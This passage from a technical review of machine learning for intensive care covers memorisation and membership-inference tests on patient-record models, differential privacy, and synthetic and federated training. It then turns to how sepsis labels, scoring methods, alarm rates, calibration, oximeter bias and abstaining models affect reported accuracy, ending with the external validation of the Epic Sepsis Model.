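- **Continuing a record:** Longer prompts brought the generated codes closer to the real ones. The closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results.
- **Membership:** Among 10,000 patients, those from the training data scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Internal vectors:** A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors predicted sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. This is odd, since continuations from the same model did contain information about them, so the classifier may have been too weak.
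- **Rare codes:** The researchers entered a patient's age and a code that appears only once in the training data. The two most worrying codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which already give away most of the sensitive information.

### A random label in every record

Planting a fact that medical knowledge cannot predict separates memory from inference more cleanly. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (November 2026), Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues randomly assigned each of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients a label, A or B, and placed it at the end of the patient's record. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on these records in the ETHOS coding, then entered each record up to the label and compared the probabilities the model assigned to A and B.

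As a check on the test itself, they deliberately overfitted another model to only 1,000 patients. The table also counts the patients for whom each model gave one label a probability above 75%:

| | AUROC for the label | Above 75% for the correct label | Above 75% for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 228,508 training patients | 0.549 | 1 | 1 |
| Full model, 28,560 held-out patients | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
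| Overfitted model, 1,000 training patients | 1.000 | 979 | 2 |
| Overfitted model, 28,560 held-out patients | 0.500 | 11,536 | 11,588 |

The full model did memorise something, because the rest of a record could not predict its label. But the effect is too weak to be much use to an attacker. At a lower threshold of 55%, the model favoured the correct label for 30,529 training patients and the wrong one for 22,311, and an attacker could not tell which patients were in which group. The overfitted model was very confident about most held-out patients but wrong about them half the time, so high confidence is not evidence that a model has memorised a patient's record.

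Stibbe and colleagues ran two other tests on a matching model without labels. In one, they gave it up to 400 tokens of a patient's record and had it generate the next 100. It reproduced slightly more of the actual tokens for training patients than for held-out ones, but the gap was at most 0.7 percentage points.

They also looked for depression in the model's output. For each patient, they gave the model just enough of the start of the record to distinguish it from every other training record, then generated 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens. They did this for 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with depression, and for the same numbers of patients without it.

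| Continuations that included depression | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Patients without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

Depression came up about 5 points more often for patients who had it, whether or not they were in the training data, so all of that difference looks like inference. This supports the same reading of Tonekaboni's results, which come from the same database, although the model and prompts were different.

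### What a null result can miss

The label test detected strong memorisation in the overfitted model, so its weak result for the full model is some evidence against strong memorisation there. But the label appears only once in each record, while a chronic disease may appear at every visit, which gives a model more chances to memorise it.

The depression test is less conclusive. The short prompts gave the model little information, and about a third of the patients with depression had their first diagnosis after the 1,000th token of the record, often too late for the continuation to reach. An attacker could also compare the model's exact probabilities with those of reference models instead of counting diagnoses in 20 continuations. Because ETHOS leaves out the bedside charts, neither test shows whether a model can memorise a series of vital signs.

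An average can also hide a serious privacy risk to a few patients. Suppose the model would reveal depression every time for one training patient in 1,000, or about 228 people. A sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of including none of them. If it included one, the average would rise by less than 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error of about 2 points.

Knolle and colleagues measured each patient's risk of a membership attack, in which an attacker tries to tell whether the patient's records were used to train a model. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients, then compared the models trained on a given patient's records with those that were not. On average, attacks did little better than guessing, but every dataset had a small group of patients whose membership in the training data an attacker could identify almost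 perfectly. In the emergency records that accompany MIMIC-IV, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew little more than their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

Privacy risk depended heavily on model size. In a collection of skin images, the share of patients with an attack AUROC of at least 0.95 rose from zero for the smallest network to 1 in 10 for one of the largest. The risk also differed between groups. Among the most exposed 1% of the emergency records, Black patients' records were 31% more common than in the whole dataset, and those of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common.

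Stibbe's label test found no such group, since the full model was above 75% for only one correct label. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Knolle's models were classifiers trained on diagnoses and the attack used real data instead of a random label. According to TUM (2026), the Munich university where Knolle works, the researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model, and to control who can use it. The assessment would take a lot of computing time for a large generative model. Stibbe's model took four days to train, so training 200 of them one after another would take more than two years.

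### When a patient returns

Memorisation can cause harm even when nobody attacks the model. Suppose a hospital's model was trained on Hugo's records from when his heart was healthy, and he later returns with a heart attack. His new heart tracing resembles his old ones, so the model may underestimate the chance that something is wrong.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect by training models with and without patients' earlier records and comparing the models' predictions for those patients' later records. With a random forest on emergency records, training on the earlier visits detectably changed 2.25% of predictions for later visits, by up to 16.7 percentage points. With logistic regression, the figures were 0.04% and 1.2 points. In the other datasets, of heart tracings and chest X-rays, some predictions shifted by more than 70 points.

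Models trained on a patient's earlier records were worse at detecting new conditions in that patient, but looked more accurate than they should when the patient's health had not changed. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the researchers deliberately included more new conditions than a hospital would normally see. The effect is most relevant to hospitals that train models on their own patients, because those patients come back. De-identification makes it hard for staff to know which returning patients were in the training data.

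### Differential privacy

**Differential privacy** limits how much the presence of any one patient can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one patient, M a training procedure that includes some randomness, and S any set of possible trained models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

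Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and researchers usually set it below 1 divided by the number of patients. If δ is small enough to ignore, ε also limits what an attacker can learn about membership. Suppose the attacker starts out 50% sure that Hugo is in the data:

| ε | Most that one patient can multiply a probability | Most certain the attacker can become |
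|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3.54 | 34 times | 97% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, which is a major advantage over k-anonymity.

The usual training method adds two steps to ordinary training:

1. For each patient in a batch, the program computes a gradient, which is the change to the parameters that would reduce the model's error for that patient.
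2. **Clipping** shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. The program adds up the gradients and adds random **noise** in proportion to C.
4. It divides the total by the number of patients and updates the model.

For a batch of B patients with gradients gᵢ, the update follows

(1/B) × [sum of gᵢ × min(1, C/length of gᵢ) + noise]

If C is 1, clipping leaves a typical survivor's gradient of length 0.5 unchanged but shrinks a gradient of length 10, from a patient who died unexpectedly, to a tenth of its length. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether either patient was in the batch. Clipping therefore most affects the gradients of unusual patients, whose records are the easiest to memorise but also the most useful for learning about rare outcomes.

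Researchers must also decide whether to protect each record or each patient. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) protects individual chest X-rays, so someone with ten X-rays gets weaker protection than someone with one. In the study of returning patients, Knolle and colleagues found that protecting single heart tracings left many predictions affected even at an ε of 1. When they protected patients by keeping only one tracing from each, which discards a lot of data, at most two later predictions changed detectably at any ε they tried, up to 1,000. Protecting patients is impossible with HiRID because it does not link a person's admissions.

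### The cost in accuracy

The clearest measurements for intensive care are from 2020. Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, trained models on the first 24 hours of 21,877 MIMIC-III stays, with and without differential privacy:

| AUROC | No privacy | Little noise (ε above 150,000) | More noise (ε in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 (3.54) |
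| Death, GRU-D | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.53 (2.65) |
| Stay over 3 days, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Stay over 3 days, GRU-D | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 (2.65) |
| Start of blood-pressure drugs, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 (0.94) |
| Start of blood-pressure drugs, convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.68 (0.66) |

With more noise, GRU-D predicted death barely better than guessing. Even with less noise, its AUROC fell by 0.20, although an ε above 150,000 gives practically no privacy guarantee. Performance fell most for predicting death, probably because few patients in the data died. Logistic regression lost less performance than GRU-D on this task, perhaps because clipping distorts training more when a model has many parameters.

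The researchers also estimated how much each group of training patients helped the logistic regression predict death. Patients who died helped most when the model was trained without privacy protections, but survivors helped most when protections were added. For predictions about Black patients, adding protections changed the most helpful group from Black patients to white patients. These averages are uncertain because influence varied widely between patients.

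The usual fairness measures did not show this change. The gap in AUROC between Black and white patients stayed about the same, probably because the model now performed poorly for everyone. A hospital that checked only this gap could conclude that privacy had no effect on fairness.

In theory, training on more patients should reduce the accuracy lost to the noise, because the same amount of noise has less effect in a larger batch. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no such benefit in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, but the diseases in that set were also rarer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

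Differential privacy also makes models much less useful when datasets are small. *Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds* (2026) tested a standard survival model on five clinical datasets with 168 to 6,524 patients. Useful results required an ε of at least 10 to 30, and the formal privacy guarantee is very weak at those values.

### Synthetic records

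A hospital can train a generative model on its patients' records and share synthetic records instead of real ones. A synthetic record need not correspond to a real person, but a generator that has memorised a patient's record could produce something very close to it, so the privacy of synthetic records depends on the model that generated them. If the hospital trains the generator with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers the synthetic records, but the noise added during training makes them less realistic.

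Renc, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Timeline Synthesis*, propose that each hospital train an ETHOS-style generator and send it to a central server, which uses all the generators to create synthetic patients and trains a single model on them. They claim "strong privacy guarantees" because the real records never leave the hospitals and the tokens hide exact times and values. But none of their four experimental stages includes a privacy attack. Hugo's hepatitis C would still have its own code, even though deciles hide his exact lactate. The server also receives each hospital's full generator, so an attacker there has more information to exploit than someone who can only query it.

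Experiments on MIMIC-IV show that synthetic records can be useful. A small real dataset combined with synthetic records did nearly as well as a large real dataset when the generator had been trained on the large dataset. Synthetic records alone did worse than the real records they imitated.

### Federated training

The parameters that hospitals send to the server in each round of federated training can reveal information about patients. For example, many models store a separate vector for each drug code. In the simplest form of training, that vector changes only if the code appears in the hospital's data. If the vector for a rare HIV drug changes after a round, the server can infer that the hospital treated someone with that drug. Cryptographic methods can hide each hospital's parameters and show the server only the combined result.

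Knolle and colleagues point out that federated training does not protect against their membership attacks, because those attacks only query the final model. Hiding the updates therefore does not prevent them.

Bai, Song and Li (2026), in *FedEHR-Gen*, tested federated training and synthetic records together. They trained generators on data from five eICU hospitals and measured how easily an attacker could identify training patients from the synthetic records. Lower scores mean less risk:

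| Membership risk | Records for predicting respiratory failure | Records for predicting death |
|---|---|---|
| All records pooled | 0.214 | 0.198 |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.262 | 0.317 |
| FedEHR-Gen | 0.236 | 0.251 |

Pooling the records had the lowest risk in both cases, so Bai and colleagues' conclusion that their method leaks less than the baselines is true only for the comparison with plain federated averaging. Federated training may leak more than pooling because each hospital trains on fewer patients, which makes memorisation easier. But pooling also puts every record in one place, where someone could steal them. The researchers acknowledge that FedEHR-Gen offers no formal guarantee and suggest adding differential privacy.

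If each hospital adds noise before it sends anything, it does not have to trust the server. But the noise has to hide any single patient among that hospital's own patients, so the smallest hospitals' contributions would lose the most accuracy.

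## What accuracy scores miss

AUROC measures how well a model's scores agree with a set of labels, so it is only as meaningful as the labels. Labels for sepsis are especially uncertain because researchers have to infer when the sepsis began.

### Building a label for sepsis

Most researchers now base their definition of sepsis on Sepsis-3, a 2016 international definition that requires both infection and organ damage. They count an infection as suspected if a blood culture was ordered close to a course of antibiotics. Organ damage means a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which gives up to four points to each of six organ systems.

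The Sepsis-3 definition does not specify which event marks the onset of sepsis. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) compared three common rules: the rise in SOFA, the first sign of suspected infection, and whichever of the two comes first. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture for Eva, the patient with pneumonia, in the second hour of her stay and starts antibiotics 30 minutes later. Her SOFA score rises by two points in the tenth hour. Her sepsis begins in hour 10 under the first rule and in hour 2 under the other two. The study excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of admission, so Eva would count as a case under the first rule and be excluded under the other two.

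Depending on the definition, they found between 867 and 2,178 cases in MIMIC-III. They then trained three kinds of model under each rule to predict sepsis up to six hours ahead:

| AUROC | Rise in SOFA | Suspected infection | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Recurrent network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Cox regression (a survival model) | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

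Boosted trees did best under every rule. But if one team published boosted trees with the third rule (0.829) and another published Cox regression with the second (0.844), readers would conclude that Cox regression was better. Much of the second rule's advantage over the third came from the choice of patients. When Cohen and colleagues applied the strictest exclusions under all three rules, the gap between the recurrent network's scores under the second and third rules shrank from 0.063 to 0.012.

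Earlier studies varied even more. Moor, Rieck and colleagues reviewed 22 of them in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (2021). The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some teams discarded patients without sepsis to balance their data. Two teams that both applied Sepsis-3 to MIMIC-III counted 570 and 1,840 cases. Of the 21 studies that computed their labels, 19 did not share their code for doing so, so nobody could trace the differences.

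### Treatment that gives the answer away

Under the SOFA rule, Eva's antibiotics start more than seven hours before her official onset. A model that raises an alarm in hour 5 gets credit for warning five hours early, although her doctor has already acted. This problem is called treatment leakage, and the model may even have detected the doctor's suspicion through the missingness flags.

A more recent sepsis label may have the same problem. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) used records from eight ICUs at Charité in Berlin. The records had no data on cultures, so they inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics and placed sepsis onset at a rise in SOFA score between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the first dose. Their models did not take antibiotics as an input, but they did take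 missingness flags and the oxygen setting on the ventilator, both of which change when staff start treating a patient. Scoring the models only on the hours before the first dose would show how much their performance depends on these signs of treatment.

The three-day rule also ties the label to doctors' decisions. Of the 5,351 Berlin stays with at least three days of antibiotics, 4,134 counted as sepsis, so predicting sepsis there is close to predicting which patients doctors will give antibiotics for at least three days. If applied literally, the rule also excludes a patient who dies on the second day of treatment.

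Other labels have their own weaknesses. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* (2025) describes a label that sets onset at the first order for a culture or antibiotic, which stops the model from using hours after treatment. But the label takes organ damage from discharge codes, which do not record when the damage happened. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes a rule that requires a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. According to *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026), the dataset of the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition, labels every hour from six hours before onset onwards as positive. This includes any hours after onset, so a model can score points for detecting sepsis that has already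 begun.

Moor and colleagues point to a related problem, circularity, which also affects the shock label in the New Delhi study. SOFA, the organ-failure score used in labelling, is calculated from blood pressure, creatinine and other measurements that the model also receives as inputs, so a model could score well by approximating SOFA. Because SOFA uses the worst values from the previous 24 hours, a label can depend on measurements up to 96 hours old. One team avoided SOFA by asking ICU doctors to label each day, but those doctors presumably looked at the same measurements.

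### Three ways to score the same model

Even with a fixed label, researchers have to decide which of a model's hourly scores to count. Do and colleagues took a convolutional network trained on MIMIC-IV and applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 stays in Berlin, of which 10.3% involved sepsis. They scored it in three ways:

- **Continuous:** Every hourly score counts. Hours within six hours of the onset are positive, and all others are negative.
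- **Fixed horizon:** One score per patient counts, taken six hours before the onset.
- **Peak:** The highest score before the onset counts.

Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so researchers must choose where to end their records. One option is to end them at discharge or on day 7, whichever comes first. The other is onset matching, which pairs each of these patients with a sepsis patient and ends their record the same number of hours after admission as the sepsis patient's.

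| | Berlin AUROC, no matching | Effect of matching, Boston | Effect of matching, Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.67 | −0.06 | minimal |
| Fixed horizon | 0.61 | −0.14 | minimal |
| Peak | similar to continuous | +0.04 | +0.08 |

In Boston, the unmatched continuous AUROC was 0.84. Matching lowered the fixed-horizon score so much because the unmatched test compares patients about to develop sepsis with patients about to go home, who are usually stable and easy to recognise.

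Peak scoring, which uses each patient's highest score, has the opposite bias. If a patient without sepsis has a 5% chance each hour of scoring above the alarm threshold, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one such score is 40% over 10 hours and 91% over 48. Patients with longer records therefore look sicker. Matching patients by record length removes this effect.

How the models are evaluated can also change which one scores higher. The network generally outperformed logistic regression, but logistic regression did better in Berlin with fixed-horizon scoring and no matching.

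Moor and colleagues recommend matching because the comparison is too easy without it, but Do and colleagues prefer continuous scoring without matching because a real warning system runs until discharge. A hospital should ask for both results, since the unmatched one is a better guide to how many alarms a ward will get and the matched one is a better test of whether the model can pick out sepsis among patients who are still seriously ill.

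Do and colleagues also tried predicting sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, when a model should have almost no specific signs of it to detect. The AUROC fell towards chance in Berlin but stayed higher in Boston, which suggests that the network had partly learned to recognise generally sick patients or local habits.

### From scores to alarms

A 20-bed unit that scores every patient every hour produces 480 scores a day. Suppose 2% of those hours, or 9.6, precede an event, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It raises 9.6 × 0.8 = 7.7 true alarms and 470.4 × 0.1 = 47 false ones. About 14% of the alarms are right, and one sounds every 26 minutes. In general, if p is the share of hours that precede an event,

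positive predictive value = sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

| Hours before an event | Specificity | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 7.7 | 47.0 | 14% |
| 2% | 95% | 7.7 | 23.5 | 25% |
| 2% | 99% | 7.7 | 4.7 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1.9 | 47.8 | 4% |

If six positive hours precede each event, the unit has 1.6 events a day and each produces about five true alarms, so the 7.7 true alarms do not represent eight different patients.

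Hospitals can reduce repeats by silencing a patient's alarm for some time after it sounds. Do and colleagues set their model to a sensitivity of 80% and tested a four-hour silence:

| Alarms per patient per hour | Boston, sepsis | Boston, no sepsis | Berlin, sepsis | Berlin, no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No silencing | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Four-hour silence | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

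In a 20-bed Berlin unit where no patient had sepsis, the model would still raise 264 alarms a day without silencing and 67 with it. Patients with sepsis in Berlin triggered 1.3 times as many alarms per hour as other patients, both with and without silencing, so silencing hardly made the alarms more selective.

How silencing affects the share of correct alarms depends on how the alarms cluster. Suppose that in the first example two patients account for eight true alarms, four each in consecutive hours. If the 47 false alarms also come in runs of about four, silencing leaves 2 true and 12 false alarms, and 14% are still correct. If the false alarms are isolated, all 47 remain, and only 4% are correct. Silencing can also hide a real change. If a false alarm sounds at 10:00 and the patient deteriorates at 11:00, staff hear no further alarm until 14:00.

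### Kidney injury under repeated prediction

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, tested whether the most accurate model is also the best one to run continuously. They trained networks on data from one Korean hospital and tested them on data from another and on MIMIC-IV, with 157,323 admissions in total. In a simulation of continuous monitoring, each network scored patients every 12 hours over the three days before kidney injury. The researchers calculated how many alerts staff would have to check to find one true case (1 divided by the positive predictive value).

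| | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, single prediction at the first hospital | 0.961 | 0.924 |
| Alert rate among patients without kidney injury | above 98.6% | 7.1–7.6% |
| Alerts to check per true case | 17.6–564 | 1.5–2.4 |

The convolutional network had the best AUROC but was useless as an alarm at a threshold of 0.5, which the alert figures use for both networks. The threshold is partly to blame, since the network's own best threshold was 0.622, which gave a specificity of 92.8% in the single-prediction test. But the threshold can't fully explain 564 checks per case, because flagging patients at random would require only 9 to 21 at these hospitals' rates of kidney injury. Either the scores broke down in the simulation or something went wrong in the calculation.

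Training to predict further ahead did not give better warnings. At all three hospitals, networks trained on data right up to the injury became steadily more accurate as it approached. In the Boston data, the AUROC of one recurrent network trained to predict 72 hours ahead fell from 0.738 three days before the injury to 0.513 at onset.

The transformer's results are probably inflated. Lee and colleagues required a stay of at least 96 hours for patients with kidney injury but only 24 hours for the others, and the median stay in their MIMIC-IV group was 1.6 days, so a network could separate many of the patients by record length. The simulation matched prediction times by their relative position in the stay, which does not remove this difference. The first alert also came a median of 73 to 93 hours before the injury. For sepsis, Do and colleagues doubt that an alarm more than 12 hours ahead would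 prompt any specific treatment.

### Patients built to test a model

Average accuracy can hide failures on patients who are obviously in danger. To look for such failures, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, constructed test cases from the records of five MIMIC-III survivors whose vital signs were healthy over 48 hours. They replaced one or more vital signs with other values from the range seen in the database, including dangerous ones, leaving everything else unchanged. This gave them 177,495 test cases. They made another 12, in which patients deteriorate over the 48 hours, by changing a healthy record step by step in the direction that most increased a neural network's error.

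The researchers labelled patients with persistently dangerous values as deaths. A model passed if its predicted risk exceeded its alarm threshold of about 22%.

| Dangerous cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM (recurrent network) | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Worsening patients | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

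The channel-wise LSTM, which processes each variable separately before combining them, did not respond to very slow breathing. For very fast breathing, it predicted an average risk of 5%. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as that input increases, even though both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous. When all six vital signs were too high, the weights offset one another, and the predicted risk fell below the healthy patient's in every case.

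A transformer responded better and detected danger at both very low and very high systolic blood pressure, but it missed the danger of very slow breathing and high temperature. Random forests responded to most variables. Adding synthetic records of patients who died to the training data, a common remedy when deaths are rare, did not solve the problem.

An obvious objection is that real patients don't look like these test cases. Someone who breathes four times a minute for two days does not keep a normal oxygen level. Pias and colleagues measured how far the test cases were from the training data using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the values in one dataset to reproduce another. The distance was 33.4 for the cases with several abnormal vital signs and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. Another test used the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening,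 movement and speech. The channel-wise LSTM gave a 1% risk to a patient who opens their eyes and talks normally but does not move in response to anything, a combination that is rare in brain injury.

The labels are also questionable. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from published normal ranges. A patient with high blood sugar for 48 hours is ill, but many such patients survive because staff treat them. A model trained on treated patients could correctly predict a risk below 22%, which this test would count as a failure.

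The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how many real patients a model would miss. The way predicted risk changes as a patient's condition worsens is stronger evidence. A predicted risk that stays flat as breathing slows to a dangerous rate, or drops as an injury gets worse, is hard to defend whatever label is used. A hospital could check its own model by finding past patients with such values and comparing their death rate with the predicted risk.

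### Risk that jumps from hour to hour

A model can also respond too much. If Eva's risk goes from 20% to 60% and back within ten minutes while nothing changes at the bedside, her nurse will soon ignore it. CAREBench, the benchmark that Keoliya and colleagues built, measures this with

L = average of |f(t) − f(t′)| ÷ |t − t′|

where f(t) is the risk predicted from the data up to time t, and the average covers all pairs of times at most 10 minutes apart. Suppose Eva's risk is 0.20 at 10:00, 0.26 at 10:05 and 0.22 at 10:10. With time in hours, the three pairs give 0.72, 0.48 and 0.12, so L is 0.44. A lower value means a steadier prediction.

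| Predicting death within 12 hours | AUROC | Instability (L) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.812 | 0.010 |
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.020 |
| GPT-2, direct | 0.760 | 0.032 |
| GPT-2, step by step | 0.711 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.304 |

Despite its accuracy, the general language model was by far the least stable. For dangerously high potassium, its instability was 10.7, while every other model stayed below 0.03. It writes out new reasoning each time, so one extra measurement can change its estimate. Averaging several answers might help but would take more computation. Tree models are steadier because they use summaries such as the minimum and median, which one new reading barely changes.

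Stability alone does not make a model useful, since a model that gives every patient the same risk would get a perfect score of zero. The random forest was fairly stable at predicting death, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged none of the patients who died. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for real changes in a patient's condition and tends to be worse in datasets with frequent measurements. Pias and colleagues warn that training a model to be smooth could make it even less sensitive to deterioration. A better measure would penalise only jumps in predicted risk that new evidence does not explain.

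### Scores that are not probabilities

Some training methods cause poor calibration. Events are rare, so researchers often give them extra weight to stop the model from ignoring them. Do and colleagues weighted them by the inverse of their frequency. If 2% of hours are positive and the weights make the two classes count equally, each positive hour counts 49 times as much as a negative one. An hour with a true risk of 2% has odds of 1 to 49. The weighting raises those odds to 1 to 1, so the predicted risk is 50%. The weighting doesn't change how the hours are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same.

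Isotonic regression can correct miscalibrated risk scores. It replaces each score with the observed frequency of the outcome among patients with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower risk. Lee and colleagues fitted it separately at each hospital and cut the networks' Brier scores by 76% to 94%, which also shows how far off the original risks were.

A low Brier score is weak evidence of good calibration when the outcome is rare. After isotonic regression, the Berlin scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the evaluation strategy. With one score per patient, predicting a 10.3% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.092.

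### Errors that begin in the instrument

Recalibrating the overall risk cannot fix an input that is wrong for only some patients. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger and comparing how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device tends to read too high in people with darker skin. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared readings with arterial blood samples. When the device showed 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in about 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients.

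A model that receives an oxygen saturation of 94% when the true value is 87% will tend to underestimate the risk. The same error can also affect the label. The lung part of the SOFA score requires an arterial blood sample, and some researchers substitute the oximeter reading when no sample is available. A patient whose oxygen looks normal may then never count as having organ damage. Staff who trust the reading may see no reason to take the blood sample that would reveal the error. If the input and the label are wrong in the same direction, the model appears to be right, and comparing its AUROC between groups will not reveal the problem.

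Researchers can directly check how oximeter errors affect a model's predictions by using databases that hold both oximeter readings and blood measurements. They can select patients whose blood was sampled within minutes of an oximeter reading, replace the reading with the value from the blood sample, and measure how much the predicted risk changes in each group. The check covers only patients whose doctors ordered a blood sample, who are probably sicker than the rest.

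### Models that can decline to answer

A model may predict a 30% risk of death because its training data included many similar patients, of whom 30% died, but it may also predict 30% when the data included no similar patients. One way to distinguish these cases is to train an ensemble of several networks with different random starting values. If five networks give a patient risks of 28%, 31%, 30%, 29% and 32%, they agree closely. If they give 5%, 60%, 20%, 45% and 20%, the average is still 30%, but the networks disagree, so the system could withhold the prediction and ask a doctor to assess the patient.

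Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible outcomes and controls how often the set is wrong:

1. Take n patients with known outcomes whom the model has not seen in training.
2. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome.
3. Sort these errors and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the hospital will accept.
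4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose error would be no larger than that.

With 99 patients and an α of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.70, the set includes any outcome with a predicted probability of at least 30%. A patient with a 10% predicted risk of death gets the set "survives", and one with an 80% risk gets "dies". A patient with a 45% risk gets both, so the set doesn't predict which will happen.

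Conformal prediction sets with a 90% target contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, averaged over all patients, however poor the model is. If 10% of patients die, a system that always predicts "survives" meets this target but misses every death. Calculating one cut-off from patients who died and another from survivors makes the guarantee apply to each group.

The guarantee also requires that new patients resemble those used to set the cut-off. Separate cut-offs still work if a second hospital differs only in how many patients die. But if it measures lactate less often or treats patients differently, the errors change, and the sets may be wrong far more than 10% of the time without any sign of it. The hospital then needs to reset the cut-offs using its own patients.

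Agreement among the models in an ensemble doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right, because networks trained on similar data can all make the same confident mistake about a patient unlike any they have seen. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. Every method's estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training data, although ensembles held up best. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested methods on medical records and found that almost all of them failed to identify unfamiliar groups of patients reliably.

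A separate detector can check for unfamiliar inputs before the model makes a prediction. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) built one into COMPOSER, a sepsis model described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. COMPOSER compares each new patient with stored examples and labels the prediction "indeterminate" if the patient is too different. It did this for roughly 20% of the prediction windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. The patients that Pias and colleagues constructed seem unrealistic because they are far from the training data, so a detector of this kind might also catch them.

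A model looks more accurate when it makes no prediction for the hardest cases, because those cases are left out of the score. At COMPOSER's rates, about 95 of the 480 hourly scores in the 20-bed unit would be blank. Researchers therefore need to report how often a model makes no prediction and what happened to those patients, as well as its accuracy on the rest. Patients from groups that are rare in the training data are more likely to look unfamiliar to the model, so they may go without a prediction most often.

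## Results from use in hospitals

An accurate alarm helps a patient only if several other things go right. Suppose a model detects Eva's sepsis. The alarm must sound before her doctor has acted, someone must notice and believe it, they must change her treatment, and the change must help. The table follows 100 patients with sepsis through this chain, using invented shares:

| Step | Share that gets through | Patients left |
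|---|---|---|
| The model flags the patient | 60% | 60 |
| Staff have not yet acted | 70% | 42 |
| Staff look at the alarm | 80% | 34 |
| Staff believe it | 50% | 17 |
| Treatment starts earlier than it would have | 50% | 8 |
| Earlier treatment prevents a death | 5% | 0.4 |

Because the shares multiply, raising the model's sensitivity from 60% to 90% would increase the number of deaths prevented only from 0.4 to 0.6. AUROC and sensitivity describe the first step, and only studies of systems in use can measure the later steps.

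### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, an American medical-records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. The model was a logistic regression built on data from three healthcare organisations, and its inputs included antibiotic orders.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alarms for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins (*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

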